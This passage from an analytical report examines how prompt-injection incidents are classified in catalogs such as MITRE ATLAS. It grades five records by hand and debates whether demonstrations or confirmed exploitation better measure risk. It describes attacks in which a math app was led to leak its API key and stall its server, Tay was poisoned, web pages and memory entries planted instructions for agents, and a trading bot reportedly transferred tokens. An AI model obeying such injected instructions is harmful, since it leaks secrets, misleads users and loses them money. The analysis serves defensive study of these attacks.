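The relevant technique labels in MITRE ATLAS haven't changed since these findings. Microsoft matched the buttons it reported to the technique of planting instructions in an agent's memory, but the July 2026 ATLAS file still labels that technique "demonstrated". "Drive-by compromise", which covers injections placed on web pages, has the same label. MITRE last edited both entries on 27 May, after all the February and March reports, but this was probably a bulk edit because many other entries have the same date.

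The label for memory is defensible, because MITRE requires a threat actor for "realized" and Microsoft had said that these companies weren't threat actors. The label for web pages is harder to defend, since whoever wrote the scam advertisement clearly was a threat actor. MITRE may want evidence that an agent read the page, or its editors may not have got to the report yet.

### Five records graded by hand

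A person grading a record has to determine whether someone attacked a target that hadn't agreed to it, whether the model followed the attacker's instructions, and whether a resulting loss is documented. Each "yes" needs a specific statement in a source, and a severity rating or an alarming headline isn't enough. The five records below come from four catalogs.

| Record | Statement that decides the grade | Grade | Where careful coders could differ |
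|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS AML.CS0016, MathGPT | The actor tested whether the application was vulnerable, and it ran the code | Demonstrated | A stranger's service stopped working |
| ATLAS AML.CS0009, Tay | The bot repeated offensive language to "innocent users" | Exploited, but not an injection | One of its functions did repeat what users dictated |
| OECD's record of the AI buttons | Microsoft found attempts, and shows success only on a fictional site | Attempted | Companies promoting themselves may not count as attackers |
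| AgentGuard AGS-2026-0020, web pages | Unit 42 reports what the pages ordered, not what agents did | Attempted | The tracker itself describes successful theft |
| AI Incident Database, Incident 1556 | A trading bot reportedly transferred about $200,000 in tokens | Exploited with documented harm | The bot may have been built to take orders from public posts |

MathGPT is the hardest of the five to grade. It was a public application that used GPT-3 to write Python code for mathematics problems and then ran the code. According to MITRE ATLAS, the actor typed prompts that made it print its secret key for GPT-3. The actor "could have" used the key to run up the owner's bill, according to the same record, so that loss is hypothetical. Another prompt kept the application running until the server was restarted.

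One coder would grade this as demonstrated, because the actor was checking for a weakness and did nothing with the key. Another would point out that the steps don't mention the owner's permission, and that an outage on someone else's server is a small harm. The scale defines a demonstration as involving no attack on a victim, so the grade depends on whether intention or consent determines who is a victim. A project should settle that in writing before coding starts. The same question applies to O'Reilly's poisoned add-on for OpenClaw.

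In Tay's case, the coders would agree that the attack succeeded but might disagree about whether it was prompt injection. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it racist language, partly through a function that made it repeat their words, and it later produced such language unprompted. The lasting damage came through the data Tay learned from, which is poisoning rather than injection, and MITRE ATLAS doesn't list prompt injection among the steps of the attack. But a coder who looked only at the repeat function could compare the case with that of the remote-work Twitter bot of 2022, which the AI Incident Database calls a prompt injection.

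A coder who has read the original report can easily grade the AgentGuard record, which is nearly impossible to grade correctly otherwise. Even then, Unit 42's clearest denial that attacks succeeded covers only ad-checking agents. For the other pages, the coder has to rely on the lack of any reported success, which supports "attempted" but doesn't prove that every attack failed.

A transaction record could show that the tokens moved in Incident 1556, but the coder would also need the Morse code message and some evidence connecting it to the transfer. If the bot was supposed to obey anyone who addressed it, the case raises the same doubt as the Instagram takeovers.

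Storing the three answers separately, each with its supporting sentence, is better than storing only the grade. Two coders may disagree about whether MathGPT's owner was a victim but still agree that the model followed the injected instructions and the server went down. The stored answers would also let someone with a different definition regrade the dataset without reopening every source.

### Whether demonstrations are enough

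One view is that a demonstration is enough evidence of risk. If a researcher can make a mail assistant forward an inbox, a thief can too. Waiting for a theft means someone has to be robbed first, and the victim may never find out. This argument is clearly right for someone deciding whether to fix a particular product.

The opposing view is that demonstrations show what researchers try, and only exploitation shows what attackers do. The observations from early 2026 support the first half. None of the 13 indirect injection cases in ATLAS involves promoting a product, but promotion was the sole purpose of the prompts Microsoft found and recurred in the other two studies. Researchers published working methods for stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them on the web pages it scanned. A company that planned its defences entirely from ATLAS would be well prepared for data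 theft, but might not check whether its assistants had been instructed to recommend a particular supplier.

The second half goes too far, because attempts also show what attackers want, and there are many more of them to study than confirmed thefts. The recorded attempts are a biased sample, though, since all three studies looked where planted text is easy to find. An injection emailed to a single law firm wouldn't appear in a web crawl, and an attacker with a valuable target has good reason to work that way.

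Attempts are also a poor measure of how often people are harmed. The number of successful attacks is the number of planted injections, multiplied by how often an agent reads each one, multiplied by the chance that the agent follows it. Google's 32% rise covers only the number planted. Successes would also have risen by 32% if the other two factors had stayed the same, but they would have fallen by about a third (1.32 × 0.5 = 0.66) if better defences had halved the chance that an agent follows an injection it reads. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more capable and attackers are automating their work. That is plausible, but testing it would take figures on how often agents read and follow such text, which would have to come from the companies that run the agents.
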